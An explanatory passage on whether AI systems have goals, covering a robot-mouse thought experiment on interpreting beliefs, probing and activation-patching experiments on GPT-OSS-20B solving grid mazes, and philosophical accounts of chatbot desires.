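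Suppose a robot mouse sniffs for cheese again and again. Each sniff points left or right, and the robot stores only n, the number of left sniffs minus the number of right ones. It faces left when n is positive and right when n is negative. Suppose it starts at n = 0 with no idea where the cheese is, and assumes that each sniff is correct with probability 0.8. A left sniff then multiplies the odds of cheese on the left by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so its credence that the cheese is on the left should be

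4ⁿ ÷ (1 + 4ⁿ)

The table also gives the credences for a robot that assumes the opposite, that each sniff is wrong with probability 0.8.

| n | Robot faces | Credence in left, if sniffs are usually right | Credence in left, if sniffs are usually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Right | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| −1 | Right | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Left | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Left | 0.94 | 0.06 |

If the robot trusts its nose, it always faces the side where the cheese is more likely to be, so we can read it as wanting to face the cheese. If it distrusts its nose, it always faces the less likely side, so we can read it as wanting to face away. Both readings are consistent, and the same stored number can stand for either belief, so we can't tell which goal the robot has even though we know everything about its insides.

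Biehl and Virgo emphasise that consistent beliefs need not be correct. Their test concerns only the system, so the robot would pass even if its sniffs were random. But the test is very strict about how beliefs change. If the counter stopped at 3, a robot that trusted its nose should become more confident after another left sniff (from 0.985 to 0.996), but its state would stay the same, so neither reading in the table would pass. Biehl and Virgo leave such approximate reasoning for other theories.

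The test also doesn't require the system to represent its goal, because Biehl and Virgo treat the reward as part of the observer's interpretation. The noughts and crosses player that looks up its moves in a table therefore seems to pass, since we can interpret its internal state as a belief about the current position, and the move it looks up is the best one for winning.

### Looking inside a language model

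Researchers can test whether a large language model's internal states contain particular information, even though they can't list all of those states. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a model OpenAI released in 2025 with downloadable weights. They gave it grids as text and asked for one move at a time. It never chose a wrong move on grids without inner walls, but in dense mazes it was right only 67 per cent of the time.

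The model's attraction to the useless key showed that something besides its instructions influenced its moves. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't always suppress this association. If so, this is a small example of messy goal-directedness.

To look for a map, they recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They trained a probe to predict, from the activations and a square's coordinates, whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, and nearly 76 per cent on 11-by-11 grids. A simpler probe, limited to weighted sums of the activations, was right only 39 per cent of the time on those grids. The first probe can do some computing of its own, so the map may not exist in the model in quite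 the form the probe produces.

The probe found the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, but it often marked several squares around each, and it missed many walls. Its single best estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were still less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's moves made sense on this map. A move that was wrong on the real grid could be right on the map if the model represented the goal in the wrong place.

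| Grid size | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58 per cent of the wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But a map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look right, because in open space two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The real grid also accounts for the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map at every size. The figures are consistent with the model acting on an inaccurate map, but they don't establish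 that it does.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had written out its reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Larger probes didn't consistently do better, which suggests that the probes weren't solving the mazes themselves.

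But reasoning lowered the map's accuracy from about 75 to 60 per cent. The model may have replaced information about the whole grid with information about its next step. Someone who looks for a representation of the goal only when the model acts might therefore miss one that was clearer earlier.

### What decoding does not show

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the goal square, but the model may not use that information. Similarly, we can estimate past rainfall from the width of a tree's rings, though the tree doesn't use this record to regulate its growth. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's moves change.

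Arghal and colleagues tried this with *activation patching*. They ran the model on two grids that called for different moves but differed only in where the agent or the goal was. Then they copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change the move, but only when the activations were copied at the part of the text that described the grid or just before the answer. The move stayed the same in the 144 control cases where it should have.

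The model may still use the map despite the negative result, because it may spread the information over many layers, so that the unchanged layers outweigh the changed one. The positive result is also hard to interpret. Copying every layer where the model reads the grid is almost like showing it the other grid, and copying every layer just before the answer may simply transfer the answer. Neither experiment changes only the supposed map. Arghal and colleagues call their patching experiments preliminary and leave the causal question open.

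More selective tests have succeeded elsewhere. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board in its activations. When they edited this representation, the model's predictions changed to match the edited board. This is better evidence that the model uses the representation than decoding alone, but the representation was of the board, not of a goal.

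### What does a chatbot want?

Philosophers who study chatbots disagree about how much a chatbot's goals depend on its internal structure. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an *interpretationist* approach, on which an agent has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of its behaviour. On this view, ChatGPT could want to be helpful without containing a stored instruction to be helpful. The interpreter would have to find desires that fit its behaviour across many conversations, including those in which it is unhelpful.

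Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both inner representations and dispositions to act. They examine several theories of what makes an inner state represent something:

- *Informational* theories require the state to carry information about it.
- *Causal* theories require the right causal connection to it.
- *Structural* theories require relations between inner states to mirror relations between the things represented, as they do on a map.
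- *Teleosemantic* theories require the state to have the function of representing it, for example because evolution or training selected the state for that purpose.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of each theory. The probes on GPT-OSS-20B support the informational condition most directly. The teleosemantic condition is harder to check, since we would need to know that training kept the map because it helped the model choose its moves or its words. Even a perfect map of the grid wouldn't amount to a desire unless the model also tended to go to the goal square.

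A *propositional attitude* is a state such as belief or desire, directed at something that could be true, for example that the agent is on the goal square. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers asks researchers to identify these attitudes from a system's mechanisms and behaviour. He imagines a "thought log" that would record an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. A probe that detects the content "agent on the goal square" wouldn't be enough to produce such a log, because a system could believe that content, want it or merely consider it. To call the state a desire, we would need evidence that it leads the system to make the content true.

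Researchers can look for such evidence by editing the system's internal state. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes such an experiment on a model that observes simulated agents and infers what they believe and want. Even if the model predicts their goals accurately, it may not have separate states for beliefs and desires that control its predictions. The experimenters edit a belief or desire inside the model and record which goal it now predicts. They also give the simulated agent the same edited belief or desire and record which goal it pursues. If the predicted and pursued goals match, the edited state affects the model's predictions in the way that the real belief or desire affects the agent.

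One could test a chatbot's own goals in a similar way, by editing the state that supposedly represents a desire and checking whether the chatbot then acts as an agent with the new desire would. A change in its next reply would be weak evidence, because the edit might only have made certain words more likely. The evidence would be stronger if the chatbot pursued the new goal through a long task, found ways around obstacles the experimenters hadn't planned for, and stopped once it succeeded.
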